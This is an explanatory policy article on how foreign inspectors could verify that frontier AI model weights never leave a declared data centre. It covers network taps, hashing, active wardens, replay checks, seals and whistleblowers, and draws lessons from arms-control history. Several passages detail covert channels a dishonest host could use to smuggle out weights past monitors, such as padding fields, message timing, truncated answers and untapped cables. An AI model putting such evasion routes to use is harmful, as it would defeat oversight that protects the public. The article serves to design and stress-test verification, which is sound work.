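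The limit also weakens with time. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to hold back a particular capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. A hidden file stays usable, so a host that can't find 16 spare chips this year can store the drive until four newer ones are enough.

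## How could a foreign party check that no weights have left?

An inspector at a declared site could check that the host follows a security standard, or that nothing large enough to be the weights has left the building. Checking the standard means auditing rules, software and staff, nearly all of which the host controls. An inspector can establish whether a terabyte of data has crossed the boundary with much less trust in the host, because that is a physical fact.

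### Auditing the controls or watching the exits

In an audit, inspectors would check a list of controls, such as the 43 in the SL5 draft. They might read the list of people with access, try to copy a weight file without a second person's approval, and look for gaps in the logs. A good result would mean that a thief would struggle to take the weights, but only while the system stayed as the host had set it up for the visit. The host could drop the approval rule the next day, and its own staff write the logs that would record the change.

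Monitoring every route by which the weights could leave avoids this problem. A trillion-weight model takes up 1 terabyte, or perhaps 60 gigabytes after heavy compression. It can leave only through a cable, on a storage device, or as a signal through the air or the power lines. An inspector who has measured everything that left doesn't need to trust the host's software or staff, but must still trust their own measurements and be sure that there is no other way out.

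Arms inspectors have monitored factories before by checking what left them. From 1988 to 2009, Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and monitored its gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could X-ray containers big enough to hold a banned missile. They didn't need to know what happened inside the factory, because the missile had a known size and had to leave by the gate.

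Weights are harder to watch for, because a drive fits in a pocket and a data centre that serves customers sends out data all day. The inspector needs to search for drives and confirm that the outgoing data is what the host says it is. The parties would probably want an audit as well. Watching the exits can reveal a theft, but locks and access rules make theft difficult in the first place.

### Counting chips and cables

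Inspectors would begin by listing what is in the building. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. One equivalent is an inventory in which the host itemises a data centre's chips, servers, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling. The counting needs no new technology, but Krawec rates the inventory's feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand it.

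For tracking weights, the storage and the cables matter more than the chips. An inspector can use the number of chips to estimate how much text the site could legitimately produce, then compare that with the outgoing traffic. The storage list shows where copies could sit. Every cable through the outer wall is a possible exit, but Naci Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that only a few fibre links leave a data centre, however complicated the network is on either side of the wall. Inspectors can trace these few links by hand, and they can treat an undeclared one as a violation without knowing what it carried.

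Neither side has to trust the other's equipment for any of this. The main worry is a cable buried in a wall, so inspectors would learn much more by watching a building go up than by first entering it when it was finished.

### Cameras, seals and searches

A count is accurate only on the day it is made, so inspectors would need cameras and seals to detect later changes. A seal is a closure that nobody can open and restore without leaving a trace. An inspector could put one on a cable duct or a spare door, photograph it and compare it with the photograph months later. Nuclear inspectors have used both tools for decades, so the equipment exists. The inspector would supply the cameras and seals because the inspector has to trust them. The host would want the cameras to face doors and ducts, not screens.

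Small gaps in coverage matter because copying the weights takes minutes. A camera that is out of action 1 per cent of the time leaves a door unwatched for 88 hours a year. Adding a second camera that fails equally often, but independently, cuts this to 53 minutes. A power cut would stop both at once, so each would need its own battery, and the door would probably need a guard. Cankaya's fullest proposal, the 2026 working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, expresses doubt that seals and sensors alone will ever give full assurance against a highly capable state. It assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards from diverse backgrounds watch the inspection equipment for as long as it is in use.

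To stop people from carrying weights out on drives, the host's guards and the inspector's could search everyone leaving through the same door and let no electronics out. The host would insist on searching the inspectors too. Both sides would watch as failed drives are shredded on site.

Servers are too valuable to shred, but before a server leaves for repair, inspectors could wipe it by filling all its memory and storage with random data and checking samples of that data. Cankaya's draft estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips, and hours for their drives. The test depends on knowing each device's true capacity. A drive that secretly had twice its labeled capacity would pass with the weights still on it, so removing the drives first is safer.

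Airports scan people every day, but a memory card the size of a fingernail is harder to find than a knife. If a search finds a hidden card nine times out of ten, a spy from a third country might accept those odds, but a host that has signed an agreement might not, because one failure would expose it. Cankaya relies on this difference throughout the draft, borrowing from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who cheats only if nobody will notice. Such an adversary holds back when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. Deterrence therefore depends on the size of the penalty, and a host that expects no more than a protest will decide that cheating is worth the risk.

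### Taps on every external link

The inspector can install a tap on each remaining fibre to copy the traffic without interrupting it. The simplest kind is an optical splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light down a second fibre. It has no electronics, so it can't run a program or store anything.

Cankaya estimates that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's total cost, or under $500,000 for a $5 billion site. Taps on the much faster links between the chips would cost between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent, or $10 million to $75 million for the same site. Copper cables, which are common inside racks, can't be tapped this way. An inspector who only wants to know whether the weights have left doesn't need the inner taps if the boundary taps capture everything. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to record and time-stamp every trade.

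At a site with very little outgoing traffic, the foreign party only needs to measure how much data leaves. The earlier limit of about 0.3 gigabytes a day, at which sending out a compressed model takes 200 days, is 29,000 bits a second, the speed of a home modem in the mid-1990s. That still allows about 100,000 pages of text a day, plenty for the results of a research project. A device that physically can't send data faster than that is simple enough for both sides to take apart and inspect.

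At a site that serves the public, an inspector can tell little from the volume of outgoing traffic about whether weights have left. A chatbot usually sends its answer one token at a time, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that each token is sent with about 200 bytes of overhead. The token itself takes up about 4 bytes. A host could hide weights in the overhead without changing the total volume, so the inspector has to check what the traffic contains.

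### Recording the traffic without reading it

No host would let a rival read its customers' conversations, so the proposed compromise is to give the inspector only hashes of the traffic, which are meaningless by themselves. A processor at the tap calculates a hash of each slice of traffic and sends it to the inspector, while the host keeps the traffic. Weeks later, the inspector can name a slice, and the host has to produce data with the same hash. Changing even one bit would change the hash, so the host can't pass off altered data as the original.

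The inspector stores only one 32-byte hash for every megabyte of traffic, or 32 megabytes of hashes per terabyte. The host has more to store. A site that sends out 500 billion tokens a day, as in the earlier examples, would produce about 100 terabytes of traffic a day, including the packaging. The *Fingerprinting* paper considers this storage cost negligible compared with the cost of the data centre.

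Even with hashes, the host can hide data in parts of the traffic that nobody can check afterwards. Internet messages contain padding and connection numbers whose values hardly matter to the recipient, so the host can use them to carry data. It can also encode data in the gaps between messages. To counter this, the paper proposes a device called an active warden, which sits on the link, overwrites these fields and sends the messages out on a fixed schedule.

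Some of the overwritten numbers have to be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack the connections. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send a hidden message, so in the paper's design both sides choose. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it with a hash before either number is revealed. The warden then combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the host picked 0110 and the inspector 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side could control the result without knowing the other's number in advance.

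A few hidden channels remain. For example, the host could cut off some answers and blame broken hardware, using the point where each one stops as a code. The paper estimates that a site with 200,000 chips could send about 1,000 bits a day this way without exceeding the normal failure rate. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take 22 million years. The host could send far more by varying the order in which messages leave, unless the warden also fixes that order.

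Traffic reaches a data centre encrypted, so the paper places the device just inside the point where the site decrypts it. If the host also encrypts traffic within the site, it has to store the keys for later checks, and the choice of keys gives another way to hide data.

### Why neither side trusts the other's chips

If the host supplies the processor that calculates the hashes, the inspector will worry that it skips some of the traffic, but if the inspector supplies it, the host will worry about letting a rival's computer read everything that leaves the building.

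A chip that both sides had examined and approved would solve this, but nobody knows how to make one. Cankaya's draft describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the trace chemicals added to the silicon during manufacture. The circuits and layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

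Cankaya therefore proposes that each side use its own chips and assume the worst about the other's. The only shared parts are pieces of glass and simple optical components, which both sides can inspect. If an inspector doubts a splitter, the host replaces it with a spare, and the inspector takes the original to a laboratory and cuts it open.

The inspector's processor calculates the hashes and sends them out through a fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the host a copy, which the host compares with hashes it calculates from its own records. If the two sets match, the data sent contains nothing but hashes. The processor could still signal through the timing or colour of its light pulses, so the host receives the hashes and sends them on with its own laser, at its own pace. The host could then alter the hashes, so a second splitter lets the inspector's processor compare what it sent with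 what went out.

This cleverly avoids a problem that arms control researchers had been unable to solve, and it requires very little of the shared parts. Each side must still build at least one simple computer that it trusts completely, even though the computer will sit in a rival's building or beside a rival's equipment, where guards and cameras have to protect it.

### Replaying answers in a sealed room

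A hash proves that the host kept its records unchanged, but not that the model produced the answers in them. To check that, someone has to replay the requests using the weights, so where they do this affects how many sites hold the weights.

One option is a data centre that both sides have verified. Harack and colleagues would pair one with narrow-purpose checking hardware inside ordinary data centres, and Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured clusters among the things that someone still has to build. A shared centre could serve many companies and countries. For confinement, though, a centre in a neutral country has an obvious disadvantage, since the host would have to send its weights there, adding another site and another journey to watch. Cankaya puts a sealed room inside the host's own data centre, so the weights stay within the boundary. A check would go roughly like this:

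1. The inspector sends in the numbers of the hashes to check, through a fibre that carries light in one direction only.
2. The host hands over the matching traffic, the model and the settings it used. A small computer belonging to each side confirms that the traffic matches the hashes.
3. Each small computer gives its side's fast AI servers the request, but not the answer that the host recorded.
4. The servers run the model, and the small computers compare the results with the recorded answer.
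5. A short verdict leaves the room. The host sees every bit of it and retransmits it.

Neither side has to trust the fast servers completely, because the servers don't receive the recorded answer. A sabotaged server that had the answer could repeat it, but without it the server can pass only by doing the calculation. The small computers do little more than compare bits, so engineers can keep them simple enough to check thoroughly.

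The inspector's servers will have held the host's weights, so the host would presumably never let the servers leave intact. The inspector's verdicts can also leak a little information. A deliberate fault report from the inspector's computer carries one bit, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults are normal.

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed room. They take a great deal of computing, but proving only a sample of answers would limit the total. Cankaya's draft uses a published measurement of about 800 chip-seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If all the proofs held, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of answers were false. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, assuming that the computing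 needed per proof keeps growing as slowly as it did in the measurements. A host could spare that many, since they make up half a per cent of the fleet.

### How much 5,000 replays can show

Suppose a site has four external fibres with a tap on each. It sends out a billion answers a day of 500 tokens each, or 500 billion tokens, as in the earlier examples. The host falsifies 0.1 per cent of the answers, meaning that the declared model did not produce what the records show, perhaps because those answers carry pieces of the weights. The inspector picks 5,000 answers at random and replays them. Each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being genuine, so the chance of missing every false one is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent.

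| Answers replayed | Chance of missing all if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | Almost none | 5% | 74% |
| 5,000 | Almost none | 0.7% | 61% |
| 10,000 | Almost none | 0.005% | 37% |

Falsifying fewer answers each day doesn't help a host steal weights undetected, because the total it must falsify stays the same. An answer of 500 tokens can carry about a kilobyte, so even a model compressed to 62.5 gigabytes needs 62.5 million false answers. An inspector who replays 5,000 of the billion answers given each day checks one in 200,000, and so would catch about 312 of the false ones, whether the host takes a month or ten years. Fifty replays a day would catch about three. Sampling is much weaker against a host that wants to conceal one forbidden answer, which has only a one in 200,000 chance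 of being checked even at 5,000 replays a day.

The calculation rests on several assumptions.

The inspector must select answers at random, and the host must not be able to influence the selection. If the host knew which 5,000 answers the inspector would choose, it could safely falsify any of the others, so the inspector should choose only after receiving the hashes. The host could also claim to have lost the records of the answers it falsified. If it produced a billion answers a day and were allowed to lose one record in a thousand, it could hide all the false answers in the example. A missing record must therefore count as a failed check. This has a precedent in nuclear inspection, where inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as Baker and colleagues note.

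The logs have to be complete, because replays can check only traffic that was hashed. If 1 per cent of the traffic left without a hash, it could carry 10 gigabytes of weights a day. The whole compressed model could then leave in about six days without any of the 5,000 replays showing a mismatch.

Every exit must also have a tap. A single undeclared fibre at 100 gigabits a second could carry the whole uncompressed terabyte in 80 seconds, and the sample would not reveal the theft because the stolen data would never have passed through a tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* states that its design assumes there are no untapped exits, and it leaves the physical monitoring to others. It also lists ways to get data out without a new cable, such as radio signals, power lines and heat. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most serious of these because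 they can carry the most data, and recommends jamming and power filters.

Finally, the replay has to reproduce honest answers exactly. At the error rate of the replay check described earlier, about one honest answer in twenty would contain a flagged token. A sample of 5,000 would then flag about 250 honest answers and five false answers. An answer filled with weights would still stand out, because hundreds of its tokens would be wrong, but one with a few altered words would not. A host whose answer was flagged could blame a faulty chip or a cosmic ray, and might be right. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly revealing investigations to determine whether the cause was error or cheating.

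Small differences between honest runs also let the host hide data without failing any check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* puts the capacity for hidden data at 0.1 bits per token. At a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a terabyte in less than three days. The earlier estimate of 200 days assumed about one-seventieth as much traffic. The three-day figure is a worst case, with every chip busy and every answer carrying hidden data. A dishonest host would come closer to it than a thief, because the host controls all the answers and can collect them by recording its own traffic on the far side of the tap, whereas a thief would need thousands of false accounts.

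Running enough replays is easier than making them exact, and their exactness determines how long the weights stay in. The paper reports that many systems already give bit-for-bit identical inference results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. It also reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published code in April 2026 that gives the same result whatever the batch, apparently with little loss of speed. If hosts had to use such code and log their settings, the remaining room for smuggling out weights could shrink towards zero.

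### Interviews and protected whistleblowers

None of these instruments can reveal a copy that left before they were installed, or one in a building the inspector doesn't know about, but a person might know about either. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) listed inspections of developers through interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews.

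Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, since these need no new technology, but can't say how well the programmes would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose that each person who knows about a secret copy of the weights has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in any given year, independently of the others. If 287 people know, the number of named contributors to GPT-4, the chance of at least one report within a year is 99.7 per cent. If only four people know, it is 8 per cent within a year and 55 per cent within ten. The 2 per cent is invented, and in a country that imprisons informants the true figure might be close to zero. Still, the owner has to keep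 all four people quiet for as long as the copy exists.

Inspectors could privately interview randomly chosen employees. If they spoke to 50 people every month, an informant among them would be harder to identify. Inspectors might also notice inconsistent stories. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a possible aid but warn that governments could abuse it. Informants, and perhaps their families, may also need to resettle abroad, and an agreement could promise this in advance.

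Using tips doesn't require anyone to trust a rival's equipment, but inspectors can't simply believe every report. An employee may hold a grudge, and a hostile agency could plant a false story to wreck the agreement. According to Krawec, nuclear inspectors guard against such errors by comparing a state's declarations with what they find on site and learn from other sources. Similarly, a tip about a hidden drive would be most useful if it told inspectors exactly where to look, so that they could check it.

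### What exists in late 2026

Few people are building the technical instruments yet. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya) describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley that brought together about 40 of them. They mostly agreed on a minimum system, with monitoring devices that can be added to existing data centres and a checking cluster with limited outgoing data. They also found that China had essentially no community working on verifying AI treaties, which is a problem because both sides need to build the system and attack it. There has since been some contact, and in November 2026 Chinese and Western authors published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

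Two hardware tests are under way. One is Amodo's pilot, mentioned earlier. Amodo describes the other, a testbed run by Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted racks of H100 servers in a research cluster with monitoring equipment. A government-funded team decides how to test the equipment, tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. Such attacks are essential because a host could buy the same equipment and practise in secret until it found a way to defeat it.

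No one had built the complete boundary device described in the *Fingerprinting* paper by April 2026. The paper's software simulation of part of it ran at 39 million bits a second, about 2,500 times too slow for a single fast link, though other researchers have built wardens that run at full speed. *Fingerprinting* suggests that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, which seems plausible. A device that can withstand a hostile intelligence agency will take longer, since Cankaya's draft still leaves open how to secure the equipment during manufacture and installation.

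In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, concludes that a treaty signed today to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the centres switch back on. To confine weights without a shutdown, inspectors could cut every external cable but one, limit that one to the speed of an old modem, seal the ducts and search everyone at the door. These steps use existing technology and do not require either side to trust the other's chips. An unreleased research model could run at such a site if the inspectors arrived before training began. The site could not host a public chatbot, because checking the chatbot's traffic needs the hashes, wardens and exact replays that engineers are still testing on a few racks.

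## Why might a state refuse such inspection?

A state might refuse because checking the sealed ducts, the single slow cable and the searches at the door would let a rival's officials study the building. To judge whether the weights could have left, inspectors need to know where the exits are, who guards them and when security failed, which is information a thief would also want.

| What an inspector asks for | How a thief could use it | A less revealing version |
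|---|---|---|
| The position of every cable through the outer wall | To choose one to tamper with | The host removes all but one before the inspector arrives |
| A log of camera failures | To learn how to cause another | A count of failures, with details only if the count is unusual |
| The names of everyone with access to the weights | To pick people to bribe or threaten | The number of people, with names only for those chosen for interview |
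| Records of how busy the chips are | To estimate the company's progress | A yes-or-no answer from software that both sides have approved |

Less revealing versions of an inspection usually leave the inspector knowing less. An honest host would prefer them because it fears spies, and a dishonest one because it has something to hide, so the inspector can't tell from a refusal whether the host is honest.

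Inspection is riskier for model weights than it was for missiles, because weights are easy to steal. An inspector who got a memory card past the guards at a data centre could leave with the model, a kind of theft that was not a practical risk when Americans X-rayed Soviet missiles at Votkinsk.

### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains how the conflict between proving compliance and protecting military secrets can block an agreement that would benefit both sides. An arms race costs both states money, so each should prefer a deal. A state can prove its compliance by opening its territory to inspectors, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why deals are rare. But inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

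An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. Leaving out some terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the condition for the minimum is roughly:

chance of being caught × value of the agreement to the host ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of cheating

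Suppose the agreement is worth 50 to the host, and the expected gain from cheating is 20. A 10 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating that requires building a secret missile factory at a cost of 15, but the chance has to be 40 per cent if cheating only requires copying a file at almost no cost.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could open up completely without risk.

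Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three sets of cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it didn't want other countries to find out.

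In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and the office that had hidden its weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. Their mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

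The third set of cases comes from the Cold War. Together, the three sets account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, which makes them important but doesn't show that fear of exposure caused every failure to agree.

### Applying the theory to guarded weights

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into bombs. Production happens slowly in a few large plants, so inspectors can check it without going everywhere. Making the bomb is a smaller, quicker job that a state could do at any of many military bases. Training a frontier model resembles producing the material, while copying the finished weights is like making the bomb, but far smaller and quicker. Inspectors could check a limit on training partly through satellite images and chip sales, but satellite images wouldn't show someone copying a file.

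The model also assumes that successful cheating soon becomes public, because a state with new weapons gains bargaining power by revealing them. The owner of a hidden AI model may gain more by keeping it secret. Inspectors can't count on a cheater to reveal it, so inspection has to be more thorough than it would be for missiles.

An agreement that tolerates some cheating needs less monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one extra weapon makes less difference. Likewise, two governments that could tolerate a few hundred hidden copies of a model might accept counting chips, which exposes much less than a search for every copy.

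### Three inspections or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over inspections in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect many underground explosions from abroad but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes. Inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, which would also give them a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven.

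Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year and ten were secret tests. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have about a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about 53 per cent. If there was only one secret test, the chances would be 3 and 7 per cent. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits would come close to guaranteeing that they found a test. Both numbers of visits were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert.

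The sides also disagreed about how the visits would work and about the wording of the treaty, so a compromise of five visits might not have been enough. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

American opponents of a full ban also argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This could work, but it would have required the right rock, a huge excavation and no leaks. The physics didn't determine which risk was acceptable. Opponents assumed that everything would go well for the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that was caught.

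Opponents of an agreement on weights could argue the same way, citing possible evasions such as a memory card that scanners miss or a server in a disused mine. Daley expects a feedback loop in AI verification, in which the host restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave more doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand even more access. Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs. Copying weights leaves far less evidence than those runs do, so the loop would probably be worse for an agreement on weights.

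The obvious counterpart to the 1963 treaty would limit training but not the use of finished models. Such a treaty could still be worth having, as the 1963 one was, but neither side would learn from it how many copies of a model the other was running.

### Asking a narrower question

Later Cold War negotiators agreed to intrusive inspections after they reduced what the inspectors could see. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth technology and radar.

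From 1986 the Americans proposed continuous inspection of only one production site. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also reassessed the danger of inspection and concluded that their generals opposed it mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. Coe and Vaynman treat it as the best example of a redesigned inspection making an agreement possible.

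At a site that holds only an unreleased research model, a meter on the one slow cable would do the same job as that sensor and reveal almost nothing about the research. Checks on a public chatbot would reveal more.

### Code that returns only the agreed answer

Software can make some of those checks less revealing. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that a human inspector inevitably notices and remembers things outside the task, whereas both sides can read a program in advance and make sure it reports only what the task requires. Software can also protect the inspector by keeping test questions hidden from the host. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and a host that has seen the questions can train its model to pass.

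In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried this with staff from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, and from Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Anthropic's server held a model and the institute's held the test questions. Each server also held an invented version in the same format.
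2. A researcher used the invented versions to write a test program without seeing anything secret.
3. Both organisations read the program and the rules on who would receive the result, then signed their approval.
4. The real model and questions travelled in encrypted form to a protected area on an H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.
5. The program ran, the researcher received the agreed result, and the protected area shut down.

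The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the program took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. An inspector who asked the same question every day would need that approval only once.

The 2024 test used no secret material. The model was GPT-2, which is small and which anyone can download, and the test set was five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a company would want to hide. Harack thinks the approach could be used at scale today, but the test is weak evidence for that.

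A later trial is more convincing. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. The trial ran in Google's cloud, so the testers relied on the chips' protections to stop Google from seeing this material. That may be acceptable between a company and a friendly institute, but the 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD processors would give rival states reason to doubt those protections. Harack likewise considers today's confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but not for secrets that a great power would try hard to steal.

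Repeated answers can also reveal more than either side intended. Suppose approved software reports every hour whether a site's chips are busy. A year of these yes-or-no answers, 8,760 in all, is enough to show when training runs began and how often they failed. Daley warns that a rival could combine such records with satellite images and job advertisements, and could store them until better AI made more sense of them. The parties should therefore agree on how many answers the inspector may collect and what each answer may contain.

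In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong notes that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. It is encouraging that some Chinese experts favour this approach. But a program can examine only what the host gives it, so it can't rule out a copy of the model on a drive in another building.

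### Inspectors who live on site

About thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk factory. Resident inspectors are better than visitors for monitoring model weights, because the exits need watching all the time. The host could also restrict residents' communications much more than those of visitors who go home every evening.

In the strictest version, the inspectors would send one agreed signal each day to report that all was well. Anything else, including silence, would count as an alarm, so the host would gain nothing by blocking the line. The inspectors' government would learn almost nothing from the signal except that the host was complying. Even a choice of four messages would let an inspector send 2 bits a day, enough to smuggle out a 256-bit encryption key in 128 days.

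A state might refuse because inspectors would go home knowing about weaknesses in its security. They couldn't memorise a terabyte of weights, but they could remember which guard is careless, and a determined inspector could memorise a key. The host could change keys and guard routines whenever inspectors left, but changing the building would be much harder.

Isolation also makes inspectors vulnerable to bribes and threats from the host, since they spend a year inside its fence and can't speak freely to their own government. Pairing inspectors from different countries would help because the host would have to corrupt both, just as two-person approval means a thief needs an accomplice.

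### Keeping military work elsewhere

Coe and Vaynman argue that the danger of an inspection depends on what other secrets inspectors could learn at the site. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let inspectors closely monitor reactors and enrichment plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Inspectors at those bases might have identified targets for a later attack. Critics called the exclusion of the bases a loophole, but Iran might have rejected an agreement that included them.

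This is the argument for Scher and Thiergart's proposal to keep AI data centres out of military facilities. Governments would have to separate the two before negotiating, because moving servers out just before an inspection would look like concealment. The weights would still be at risk, because they have to be in the building under inspection.

### An international inspectorate

States could have an international body carry out the inspections and report only whether a host is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could entirely avoid the conflict between inspection and secrecy if both sides trusted the body. But each side would worry that the body was biased or that the other side's spies had infiltrated it, as the CIA did with the weapons inspections in Iraq.

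In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined who has carried out verification under past arms control treaties. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, which covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used an international body in 4.9 per cent. In treaties among many states, they used an international body in 47.4 per cent of cases.

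International bodies used remote monitoring, such as permanently installed cameras, at eight or nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Remote monitoring suits weights because even a few minutes' gap in coverage matters. Judging by these figures, the United States and China would probably inspect each other under an agreement between only the two of them, while a wider agreement would seem to need an international body.

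Inspectors would be hard to recruit and keep. Those at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits employment to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this limit for a loss of expertise. With a similar limit, a staff of 100 inspectors would need at least 14 replacements a year.

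Governments could solve the pay problem. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, 2 per cent of the price of one $5 billion data centre. Stopping inspectors from taking jobs at AI companies afterwards would be harder. A former inspector would know how several competitors guard their weights, so the host would want a long ban on such jobs, which would put off good candidates.

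Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that monitors continuously and sends inspectors automatically when it detects unusual computing activity. Inspections would be automatic because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. But a false alarm would send foreigners into a guarded site, so the host state would fight over every detail of the trigger.

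*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, also uses the same database, scoring the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including how deep inspectors can go and whether the host can refuse them.

| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 58.69 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
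| Iran nuclear deal | Iran and six powers | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Many states | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty | Many states | 13.82 |

On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones. But the treaty on biological weapons, which are extremely dangerous, scored near the bottom. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does, and that verification was strongest where both sides had equal reason and ability to demand it. The Iran deal doesn't fit that explanation well, since the two sides were far from equal. Wan and colleagues expect AI rules to rely mostly on reporting and other light measures.

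Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and Wan and colleagues chose the weights in the score themselves. The database also covers only agreements that states reached, so it omits the full test ban that failed in 1963. It can show what successful inspections looked like but not how often states refuse them.

### Would rivals ever agree?

Harack and colleagues, the most prominent optimists, think governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years, but their claim is mainly about technology. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also put verification at the centre of their proposed halt, because they assume the United States and China won't trust each other.

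Sceptics doubt that better instruments would change much. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, argues that hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. The INF Treaty is a good answer to the first argument, because two hostile states accepted inspectors and gave up missiles that both had considered important. The second argument is harder to answer, because catching a host with a secret copy achieves little if the other side prefers to overlook it.

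Daley gives a different reason for refusal. A state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little to gain from an agreement that gives its rival warning, while the state that is behind may welcome one. By this reasoning, the United States may be harder to persuade than its rival, though during the Cold War it usually asked for more inspection than the Soviet Union did.

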